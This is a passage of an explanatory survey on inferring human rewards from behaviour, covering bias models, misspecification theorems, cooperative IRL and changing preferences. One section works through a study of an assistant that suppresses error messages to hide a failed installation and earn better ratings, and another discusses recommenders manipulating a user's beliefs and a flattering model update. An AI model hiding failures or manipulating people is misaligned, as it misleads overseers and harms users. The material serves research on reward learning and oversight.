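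To correct for this, Bobu and colleagues give a path less weight the more similar paths surround it:

$$P(\xi \mid r) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}, \qquad s(\xi, \xi') = e^{-\lVert f(\xi) - f(\xi')\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

Here *f* lists a path's features and σ sets how close two paths must be to count as similar. Each of five identical paths gets a fifth of the usual weight, which brings all three rows of the table back to 0.73.

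The researchers tried this with 12 people, who showed a robot arm how to carry a mug while keeping the mug low over the table, away from a laptop or away from themselves. They repeated the inference with ten random samples of paths. For the laptop task, the corrected formula gave more consistent answers than the uncorrected one with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths. With 300 or 1,000 paths, the two were equally consistent.

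When Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the corrected formula was less consistent than the ordinary one. They suspect that the ordinary formula was consistent here because a few demonstrations with no similar alternatives outweighed the rest. That would make it consistent even if the people who gave those demonstrations were unusual. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so the test can't show which formula was more accurate. The correction also depends on the robot's list of features, so it may treat two paths as similar when they differ in a way that matters to the person.

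A comparison has only two options, so it avoids this problem, but duplicates can still distort a reward model trained on many comparisons. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show how this happens when annotators disagree. The standard training method ranks answers in order of their average win rate against the other answers. Suppose 70% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 30% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 70% of its comparisons and B wins 65%, so A comes first. Adding a near-copy of C to the data leaves A at 70% but raises B to 77%, which puts B first, because everyone prefers B to both C and its copy.

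Nobody's preferences changed, and most people still like A best. Language models often write several similar answers to the same question, so near-copies are easy to add by accident. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others. If C and its copy each count half, A ranks first again. They prove that near-copies have little effect on the rewards their method learns. In a test on answers to a single question, with language models as annotators, near-copies changed the standard method's rewards significantly more than those of the new method.

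## Systematic bias and what behaviour alone cannot settle

Random slips go in different directions, so a robot that has the correct β can average them out with enough data. A bias pushes behaviour the same way every time, so a robot that treats all errors as random will mistake it for a preference and become more confident with each repetition.

In an Alignment Forum essay, Steinhardt and Evans show this with an example of procrastination. A student has nine days to write a paper. She loses one point on the day she does the work and gains *R* points for finishing, and finishing late is very slightly worse than finishing early. She relaxes for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth. A perfectly rational student would write it on the first day or never.

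Suppose an observer assumes β = 5 and considers two possibilities, that *R* is 2.5 (the student cares) or 0.5 (the paper isn't worth the work). A student who cares loses almost nothing by waiting one more day, so under the Boltzmann rule she waits half the time. One who doesn't care waits 92% of the time. Six days of waiting favour "doesn't care" by 40 to one, and eight days by 136 to one. Finishing on the last day favours "cares" by only 13 to one. So even after she finishes the paper, the observer believes, at ten to one, that she didn't want to write it.

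Steinhardt and Evans ran a fuller version in which the observer also estimated how noisy the student was. After six days, the observer was very confident that she didn't care. When she finished, its estimate of *R* returned roughly to its starting value because it attributed the whole episode to noise.

### Putting the bias into the human model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, replace the rational planner with one that gives in to temptation. Their planner uses *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies a reward that is *d* steps away by

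$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

where *k* sets how impatient the person is. Unlike the usual discount factor, this curve can reverse a person's preferences as a reward gets closer.

Suppose *k* is 1, a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 6 points and a donut is worth 4. Someone setting out for lunch sees these options:

| Plan | Steps away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Café, by the direct route | 8 | 0.67 |
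| Café, by a longer route | 9 | 0.60 |
| Nearest donut shop | 6 | 0.57 |
| Another donut shop, on the direct route | 7 | 0.50 |

She heads for the café by the direct route. When she reaches the donut shop on the way, the donut is worth its full 4 points and the café one step further on is worth only 3, so she stops for a donut. No rational preference explains this walk, because she would have gone to the nearer shop if she had wanted a donut and kept walking if she had wanted the café.

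Evans and colleagues call her *naive*, because she doesn't foresee her own change of mind. A *sophisticated* planner has the same tastes and impatience but knows that she would give in and get a donut on the direct route, so she takes the longer one. Her detour looks pointless to an observer who doesn't consider temptation.

The observer infers a person's tastes, impatience and type of planner together. In one test, the data showed the same person eating donuts twice and reaching the café once, by the longer route. The observer assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café. An observer without the temptation model inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the café visit as noise.

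Evans and colleagues had no true answer to compare this with, so they asked 50 people, and 54% chose the café. With a margin of error of seven points, that is consistent with an even split, but still far from what simple counting would suggest. In another experiment, 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation for the naive walk, but they had already seen the person go to the café twice. People who had not seen those visits more often mentioned a false belief, such as not knowing about the nearer shop, or a preference for the second shop's donuts.

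A person's false beliefs can mislead an observer as badly as temptation can. Someone who walks to a café without knowing it has closed seems to have wanted a walk. Predicting behaviour more accurately doesn't always expose such errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. An observer who understands the goal but makes a few mistakes about how the work leads to it may predict fewer days correctly.

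### When a bias helps

Behaviour can reveal more about what someone wants when she has a known bias than when she is perfectly rational. A rational student who writes the paper on the first day reveals only that *R* is above 1. Suppose instead that the observer knows the student is a naive planner with *k* = 1, and that the reward comes the day after the work. Working today is worth −1 + *R*/2 to her, and the plan to work tomorrow is worth −1/2 + *R*/3. She works on the first day if *R* is above 3, on the last day if it is between 2 and 3, and never if it is below 2, so her delay narrows down how much she cares about the reward.

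In experiments with several biases from psychology, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that knowing which kind of irrationality a person has can lead to better inferences than watching a perfectly rational person (*Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*). Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report this finding in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Chan and colleagues also found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality can lead to large errors.

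The observer in the example needs the right *k* as well as the right kind of bias. If *k* is really 0.5, finishing on the last day means *R* is between 1.5 and 2, not between 2 and 3. Economists who estimate impatience from real delays face a similar problem. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) shows that common assumptions about the form of the model can lead to widely varying estimates of a person's time preferences.

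Researchers can try to learn a bias from behaviour instead of choosing one from a textbook. If they know what people want in some tasks, they can train a network to predict behaviour from the reward, then use that network as the model of human behaviour in tasks where the reward is unknown. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested ways of learning biases from demonstrations in many similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without some prior knowledge.

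### Any reward fits some planner

The difficulty isn't only practical. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into two parts, a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the result:

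$$\pi = p(R)$$

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer every advantage by assuming that it already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function fits, because some planner turns it into the observed policy. Here are five explanations of the same rug owner:

| How the owner plans | What the owner wants |
|---|---|
| Sensibly, with some human weaknesses | Quick deliveries and a clean rug |
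| Acts the same way whatever they want | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | One point for each action they in fact take |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid each action they in fact take, at one point a time |
| Like the first row, but aims for the worst result | Slow deliveries and a muddy rug |

The last row works because two reversals cancel out. The planner −*p* reverses the sign of every reward and then plans as *p* does, so −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same policy as *p* applied to *R*.

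Watching a perfect planner in more environments can reduce the ambiguity about its reward, but that can't help here because all five rows predict the same behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the owner's behaviour.

Most people would dismiss the last four rows as contrived and prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't single out the first row. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

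1. A program for any planner and reward that fit the owner becomes a program for the owner's policy with one short addition, an instruction to run the planner on the reward. The policy is therefore never much more complex than the simplest explanation.
2. A program for the policy becomes a program for the second, third or fourth row with a few more instructions. These absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest.
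3. The sensible explanation is probably much longer, because it has to record how strong each human weakness is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The first two steps are proved for any programming language in which the additions are short, but the third is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what counts as irrational. A sensible explanation has to settle such disagreements, which takes information that isn't in the behaviour.

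The result about the last row, where the owner wants a muddy rug and plans badly, doesn't need the conjecture, because two minus signs add little to the length of any program. Even a small difference in length may still matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits would favour the shorter explanation by about 1,000 to one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the sensible explanation is shorter, and which one is shorter can depend on the programming language.

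### What has to be assumed

An observer therefore needs some assumption about people that it didn't learn from watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption* because it defines what counts as acting reasonably. The Boltzmann rule and the temptation model are both examples. Asking the owner doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is another piece of behaviour. A planner that makes people say the opposite of what they want would also fit that answer, so the observer still has to assume that people usually mean what they say.

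This doesn't mean that all assumptions are equally good, or that none will do. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share normative assumptions, and write that their result is "no reason for despair". They hope that a few modest assumptions about the planner and the reward will let a machine infer the rest from data. One example they consider promising is to start with a planner that is rational apart from noise and adjust it to fit a person with systematic biases.

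Evidence about a person's internal reasoning could also help. Suppose a poker player with a strong hand calls a bet. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he will win. The two rewards are exact opposites, but the call fits both. An observer could distinguish them by seeing whether her decision depended on her cards or on her opponent's manner. But that requires knowing which part of her thinking represents the cards, which must also be inferred.

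### How far a small error can spread

No assumption about people will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the human model distorts the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues give two answers, one alarming and one reassuring.

A theorem about tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how far to turn a wheel, shows that a nearly correct model of behaviour can still lead to a badly wrong inference. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's predictions but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. In the simplest example, the person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown weight, θ, determines whether the reward favours numbers near 0 or near 1. The true θ favours numbers near 0, but the person greatly overrates a range of numbers next to 1, so narrow that their overall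 behaviour hardly differs from the model's predictions. If the robot observes only a choice of 1, it wrongly infers that the reward favours numbers near 1.

This person is artificial, because the error sits on exactly the action that the robot happened to see. Hong and colleagues therefore also ask what happens on average, and prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\big]$$

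θ\* is the true list of reward weights and $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one, so the left side is the average squared error. π\* is the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the person's actions, of the log of the real probability divided by the predicted one. It is zero when the model is perfect. Halving the divergence halves the upper limit on the error.

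The theorem requires both the person and the model to be *strongly log-concave*. This means that a plot of any action's log-probability against a reward weight must bend downwards everywhere, and *c* is the smallest amount it bends. When *c* is small, the theorem guarantees little.

For example, let θ be how many points better the route round the rug is than the route across. The true value is 1. The robot assumes β = 1, and its model predicts that an owner with θ = 1 will go round 73% of the time, but the owner goes round 80% of the time. The robot therefore infers that θ is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, which gives a squared error of 0.15. The divergence is 0.013. If the robot knows that θ lies between −2 and 2, then *c* is 0.105 and the theorem limits the squared error to 0.24. If θ could lie anywhere between −5 and 5, *c* falls to 0.0066 and the limit rises to 3.9. At the ends of that range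 the owner almost never takes the worse route, so a tiny change in behaviour corresponds to a large change in θ.

The condition can also fail completely. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which moving up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Moving up is the best choice when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A person who moves up could therefore have a low θ or a high one, and a slight error in the model can switch the estimate from one to the other. In general, avoiding this failure requires that an action that becomes less attractive as a weight rises does not become attractive again as the weight rises further.

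The theorem also assumes that the correct human model would recover the true reward exactly from the same data, so it doesn't cover ambiguity or a shortage of data. The divergence may also be hard to bound. Hong and colleagues prove that it grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount factor. But with five actions, rewards of up to three points, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.95, their bound is 900, while the divergence for a model that gave all five actions equal probability would never exceed 1.6.

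Their experiments are more encouraging than these constants. In grid worlds and a moon-landing game, they simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning. In every case, small divergences went with small reward errors. They also collected landings from ten people, who tended to underrate gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards a policy copied from these people, the inferred position of the pad got closer to the true one. But the robot had only one number to infer in each experiment, and in the last test the researchers improved the assumed model by moving it straight towards the correct model, a direction they wouldn't know in a real project.

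### Which errors each model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask exactly which kinds of behaviour can differ from the assumed model without ever leading to a wrong conclusion when data is unlimited. They consider two standards for the inferred reward. The weaker requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

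| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies matter | If the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best actions are always the most likely ones and every action has some chance | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy (the person also values randomness) | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

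The Boltzmann row shows that the rule tolerates a person who makes mistakes more often in some situations than in others, as long as the best action is still the most common. The procrastinating student breaks this condition on the first day, because her most likely action is to wait. With unlimited data and no short list of candidate rewards, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. A wrong β misled the robots in the earlier examples because they had few observations and a short list of candidates.

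None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about how the world works. In 2023, Skalse and Abate thought a slightly wrong value would probably still give a similar ranking. Their longer 2024 paper shows that this isn't guaranteed, since the inferred reward can be very far from the true one however small the error.

The cause is the ambiguity that demonstrations leave even when the model is correct. Suppose the owner's discount factor is 0.95 and the robot assumes 0.96. The robot can add potential shaping that assigns the hall a potential of 1,000 points, and the reward will fit the demonstrations equally well. Under the true discount factor, the shaping no longer cancels out. It adds ten spurious points for every step into the hall, enough to outweigh any preference the owner has about the rug.

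A wrong belief about the world has a similar effect. Suppose the robot thinks muddy wheels leave a mark on 75% of crossings, while the owner correctly believes 74%. The owner's behaviour shows that the risk of a mark is worth −1.5 points per crossing on average. With the robot's figure of 75%, rewards of −100 for a mark and +294 for no mark fit that average. With the correct figure of 74%, the same rewards average +2.4, so a robot that had inferred them and later learned the right figure would go out of its way to cross the rug.

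The two results are compatible because the groups consider different sets of reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume a reward function with a few weights, which the data determine. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including ones no sensible designer would accept, such as 294 points for not leaving a mark. They confirm that ruling out some functions in advance, such as those that depend on an action's outcome, can help if the true one remains.

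Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. Such a reversal need not do much harm. At β = 1, an owner who dislikes mud by a hundredth of a point goes round the rug 50.25% of the time, and one who likes mud by the same amount goes round 49.75% of the time. A robot could easily confuse the two, but the owner would lose only a hundredth of a point per trip. Skalse and Abate's measure of distance ignores the size of the rewards, so it counts this as the largest possible error.

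### Whether there is a reward function to find

All of these results assume that the person has a true reward function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing in part that some values can't be measured on a single scale.

Suppose the owner can't decide whether to keep a grandmother's worn rug or replace it with one that is easier to clean. If the two options had equal rewards, taking ten euros off the new rug would be enough to make the owner choose it. For many people it wouldn't be, so neither option is better for them, but the two aren't equal either. No reward function can represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A robot that saw the owner hesitate would infer that the rewards were nearly equal and choose the new rug once it was ten euros cheaper.

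One reply is to model the owner as having several reward functions, perhaps one for family history and another for convenience, and to call an option better only if all of them rate it higher. The ten euros then don't settle the choice, and the robot leaves it to the owner. This calls for different behaviour from the robot's usual uncertainty over several candidate functions, though the two look similar. A robot that mistook the owner's divided values for its own ignorance would keep asking until an arbitrary answer decided the matter.

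For a task as narrow as carrying groceries through a hall, a single reward function may still be a good enough summary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose more broadly that an assistant should follow standards suited to its role and agreed on by the people it affects. Several reward functions for one owner don't provide such standards. If the owner's flatmate also walks through the hall, even a perfect account of what the owner wants doesn't determine how much the robot should do for the flatmate.

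## People who react to the machine or cannot see what it does

Most of the methods so far treat the person as a fixed source of data. But someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may act differently to teach it, and someone who rates a robot's work can only rate what they think it did. What a person wants can also change, sometimes because of the machine.

### Teaching instead of doing

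*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes learning as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. At each step, both choose an action and see what the other did. If the robot learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get coffee for the owner rather than for itself. Teaching and learning raise the shared reward, so both players have a reason to do them even though the rules don't mention either. The off-switch game has the same structure.

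In this game, an expert demonstration isn't always the person's best move. In one example, a person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 points to the person and a staple 0.51.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
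| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Someone working alone would make two staples, but the robot would infer from this a much stronger preference for staples than the person has. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02 points and the robot produces four points more. Making one of each is better whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55 points.

People can also teach a robot by doing nothing. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cooking task in which the person sometimes waits instead of picking up an ingredient. Waiting would be a mistake for someone cooking alone, but here picking up an ingredient is more likely than waiting to confuse the robot about the recipe.

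Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people who steered a robot around a grid with several good areas. An expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while a teacher visited the other good areas too. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot had lower regret after learning from the teacher, even though it used ordinary maximum-entropy IRL and assumed it was watching an expert. It learned best when it assumed a moderate rationality level. If it assumed near-perfect behaviour, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the teacher couldn't show which was right.

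The simulated teacher knew how the robot would interpret each path, but a real owner has to guess and may not be trying to teach at all.

### Which assumption is safer

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what a robot should assume when it doesn't know whether a person is teaching it. A *literal* person just does the task, while a *pedagogic* person chooses actions that will inform a robot that assumes the person is literal.

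Their example is about walking on grass, but it also works for the rug in the hall. Suppose the routes across and round the rug are equally long. An owner who minds people walking on the rug goes round it. An owner who doesn't mind picks a route at random if they are literal, but always crosses if they are teaching, because only crossing shows the robot that the rug is fine to walk on. The robot starts out thinking the owner is equally likely to mind or not, and watches them make one trip. It then has its own errand, where crossing the rug gains three points if the owner doesn't mind and loses one if they do.

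After seeing a trip round, a robot that assumes a literal owner puts the chance that they mind at 67%. It still crosses, because a one-third chance of gaining three points outweighs a two-thirds chance of losing one. A robot that assumes a teaching owner is certain that they mind, so it stays off. These are the average points from the errand:

| | Literal owner | Teaching owner |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes a literal owner | 1.00 | 1.00 |
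| Robot assumes a teaching owner | 0.75 | 1.50 |

Milli and Dragan prove that, whenever person and robot share a reward, wrongly assuming a teacher does at least as badly as wrongly assuming a literal person. The proof compares the four cases in order:

1. With a teaching owner, the robot that assumes a teacher does at least as well as the other robot, because it has the right model.
2. The literal-minded robot does at least as well with a teaching owner as with a literal one, because the teacher is trying to help that robot.
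3. With a literal owner, the literal-minded robot has the right model, so it does at least as well as the robot that assumes a teacher.

The theorem compares the two mistakes, so it doesn't show that robots should always take people literally. In the example, a robot that assumes its owner is teaching gets more points on average if over a third of owners teach.

Data from people support the literal assumption more strongly. Milli and Dragan reused an experiment in which 60 online workers walked through grids with three colours of tile, each colour either safe or dangerous. Some workers, the literal group, earned points only for their own walk. Others, the teachers, were told that a learner would watch them, and earned the learner's points as well. The teachers often visited several safe colours and looped over the same tiles. As the theorem predicts, a robot that assumed it was being taught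 did worse with the literal group than a literal robot did with the teachers. But even with the teachers, it did slightly worse than the literal robot, though that difference wasn't significant.

One reason is that the literal model described 30% of the teachers better than the teaching model did. In simulations, this mix of teachers lowered the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching to 90%, which was still higher than the literal-minded robot's accuracy. The teachers must therefore have differed from the model in other ways too. A mixed model predicted the teachers' actions much better, but giving it to the robot didn't improve the robot's inferences.

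As with the 99 days of boring work, a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inference. Milli and Dragan prove this with a counterexample that also applies to the hall example. Of three owners who don't mind the rug, two cross it and one goes through the garden. Of six owners who mind, two go through the garden and four go round. Model A predicts exactly these proportions, while model B wrongly predicts that owners who mind use the garden two times in three. Only a trip through the garden leaves doubt about whether the owner minds. If both kinds of owner are assumed equally likely at the start, model A gives a 50% chance that an owner who uses the garden minds. Model B gives 67%, which is correct because two of the three owners who use the garden mind.

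Model B does better here only because its error makes up for a wrong prior. Two thirds of these owners mind the rug, and a robot that used that figure as its prior would do best with model A. The example means that developers should test a model's inferences as well as its predictions, but it isn't a reason to prefer inaccurate models.

### Inferring a goal while helping

Early versions of the cooperative game had only a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled it up to building houses in Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. The person sees a blueprint of the house, but the assistant sees only what the person does. Whenever either of them places or removes a block, they gain a point if the change is correct and lose a point if it is wrong.

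A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to estimate which type of block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. A search then uses those estimates to try out sequences of actions. If there is a 70% chance that a position needs stone, placing stone there gains 0.4 points on average. At 40%, it loses 0.2 points on average, so the assistant does better to work elsewhere until the person's actions make the plan clearer.

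The assistant also needs a simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight, using recordings of five people building 18 houses:

- Simulated people trained only to maximise reward, including one that approximated the Boltzmann rule, predicted real actions poorly. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people.
- Copies of the recorded behaviour predicted actions well but built too slowly, because small errors added up.
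- Combining a copy with planning matched people's speed and predicted their actions nearly as well as the copies did. These models also produced the best assistants.

Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had placed several blocks wrongly and the person broke one or two, it often removed the others.

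This shows that goal inference during a shared task can work with real people and a huge number of goals. The imitator was a fairly weak baseline, though, because it learned from only nine recorded sessions with a human helper. Every participant also had a complete, fixed goal from the blueprint, and both players could see every block.

### When hiding an error earns a better rating

Raters often can't see everything the machine did. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, people watching a video sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when a machine trains on such judgements.

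In the paper's main example, an assistant installs two pieces of software and the user sees only a log. Installing the first is worth 1 point. If the second also works, the total is 11, and if it fails, the total is −4. The assistant can hide a failure by suppressing error messages, but this loses more points, here set at 5, for a total of −9. The log then looks exactly as if the assistant had stopped after the first installation, which is worth 1.

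Suppose a user who sees this log thinks there is a 20% chance that it hides a failure. They value it at 0.2 × (−9) + 0.8 × 1, or −1, which is better than the −4 for an honest report of failure. If the second installation works half the time, the averages are:

| What the assistant does | True value | Value to a user with 20% suspicion | Value to a user with 60% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, and reports any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
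| Tries, and hides any failure | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Stops after the first installation | 1.0 | −1.0 | −5.0 |

With the trusting user, training favours hiding failures. With these numbers, honest reporting wins only if the user's suspicion is above 50%.

Suspicion can cause a different problem. If the second installation works only one time in five, trying it is worth −1 on average, so the assistant should stop. But the user with 60% suspicion values the short log at −5, so training favours trying anyway, because the attempt leaves a clear record. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, where the machine gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They call the first problem *deceptive inflation*, where the machine looks better by making people overestimate it, though neither problem requires an intention to deceive.

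They prove a theorem for cases where what the rater sees depends only on what happened. If training on the ratings leads to a policy that isn't truly optimal, that policy shows at least one of these problems compared with a truly optimal policy that the ratings reject. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a rater who is Boltzmann-rational about what they believe happened.

### Modelling what the rater believes

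The remedy that Lang and colleagues explore is to put the rater's beliefs into the human model. The grounding of a log is then the set of things the rater thinks may have happened, each with its probability. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, but it now compares average rewards over these possibilities:

$$\bar r(o)=\sum_{\xi} B(\xi \mid o)\, r(\xi)$$

Here *o* is what the rater sees, and $B(\xi \mid o)$ is how likely they think it is that trajectory ξ produced *o*. The machine needs this probability for every trajectory and every possible observation.

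Even then, the data may not be enough to determine some rewards. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the user considers the two equally likely, their choices show only that the average value is 11. Rewards of 100 for success with suppressed messages and −78 for success without them fit those choices as well as 11 for both, but an assistant trained on them would learn to suppress messages.

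In four small tests with simulated users, ordinary training never found the best policy. Training with the correct belief model found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding errors because of this ambiguity. The researchers also prove that without this ambiguity, small errors in the belief model lead to only small errors in the inferred values.

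People don't hold probabilities over complete sequences of events, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features instead, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. The rater's score and the true value then have the same form:

$$\text{score}(o)=\sum_k \epsilon_k(o)\,w_k, \qquad \text{value}(\xi)=\sum_k \lambda_k(\xi)\,w_k$$

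Here $w_k$ is how much the person cares about feature *k*, $\epsilon_k(o)$ is how strongly they believe it is present, and $\lambda_k(\xi)$ is how strongly it is actually present. The machine needs the list of features and both sets of strengths. It can then attribute a good score to grasping the ball, which the rater believed they saw, rather than to hovering in front of it.

An owner's false belief is as useful as a true one if the machine correctly models what the owner believed. Suppose the owner cares about a clean rug and an intact vase. If they always believe that both are fine or both are spoiled, their scores determine only the sum of the weights they give the rug and the vase. Adding one clip in which they believe that only the vase broke lets the machine work out each weight, even if the vase was intact. More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible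 trajectory can be written as a weighted sum of the features the owner believed they saw in various clips.

Nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré also study a looser requirement, which they call *covering*. A covering model can differ from the person's beliefs as long as it can express every combination of values and feedback that the correct model allows. If it also leaves no ambiguity of its own, it can replace the correct model. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large neural network, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested this. A richer set of features makes covering easier, but removing the ambiguity then takes more varied feedback.

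### When wants change

A person who sees everything and answers honestly may still give conflicting answers at different times. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant that assumes a fixed reward function would multiply the likelihoods of the two requests and conclude that it doesn't know what Alice wants. But she may have been clear both times, and the assistant would then need a way to decide which request should count.

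The question is harder when the machine can affect the answer. In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would hate the first showing, which is worth −100 points to him, but it would turn him into a believer, and each later showing would be worth +100. If the system adds up Bob's reward as he feels it at the time, the total is positive from the third showing onwards. The original Bob would never want to see the theories, even if he became a believer, while Bob the believer would always want to see them, even if he stopped believing.

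Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to whose preferences should count:

| Whose preferences count | What it costs |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please, as with Bob |
| The person's at the end | The earlier person has no say, so manipulation can pay off even in a single step |
| The person's at the start | It can lock in views the person would have outgrown, or leave the later person miserable |
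| Those they would have had without the machine | The machine gives up on helping them develop further, and may still influence them |
| The person's at each moment, but the machine may not alter how their wants develop | The machine may be able to do hardly anything |
| The person's at the next step only | The machine is less capable and may still use tricks such as clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
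| One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it may still change the person |
| Every version the person could become: each must find the result at least as good as if the machine did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option that passes |

The third option gives the machine no incentive to change what the person will want later, but it is not always safe. The philosopher Derek Parfit described someone whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one even after he came to dislike that life.

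Among current methods, recommender systems that maximise engagement over time are close to the first of these options. Training chat assistants on people's judgements of finished replies is close to the second, which rewards an assistant for winning the rater over during the reply. The flattering GPT-4o update showed how such ratings can mislead. Learning a reward model once and then training against it is close to the third.

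We can't tell from the numbers alone which option is right. Bob's numbers could also describe someone who dreads their first swimming lessons and later loves to swim, and many people would want an assistant to encourage that change. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct answer, but they point out that people manage to help each other acceptably without one. The last option in the table should restrict an assistant very little in narrow tasks. The owner's taste in rugs may change, but they will probably want the groceries to reach the kitchen both before and after. The option is much more restrictive for an assistant that gives health advice or chooses someone's news, because changing the person's mind may be the main effect of using it.
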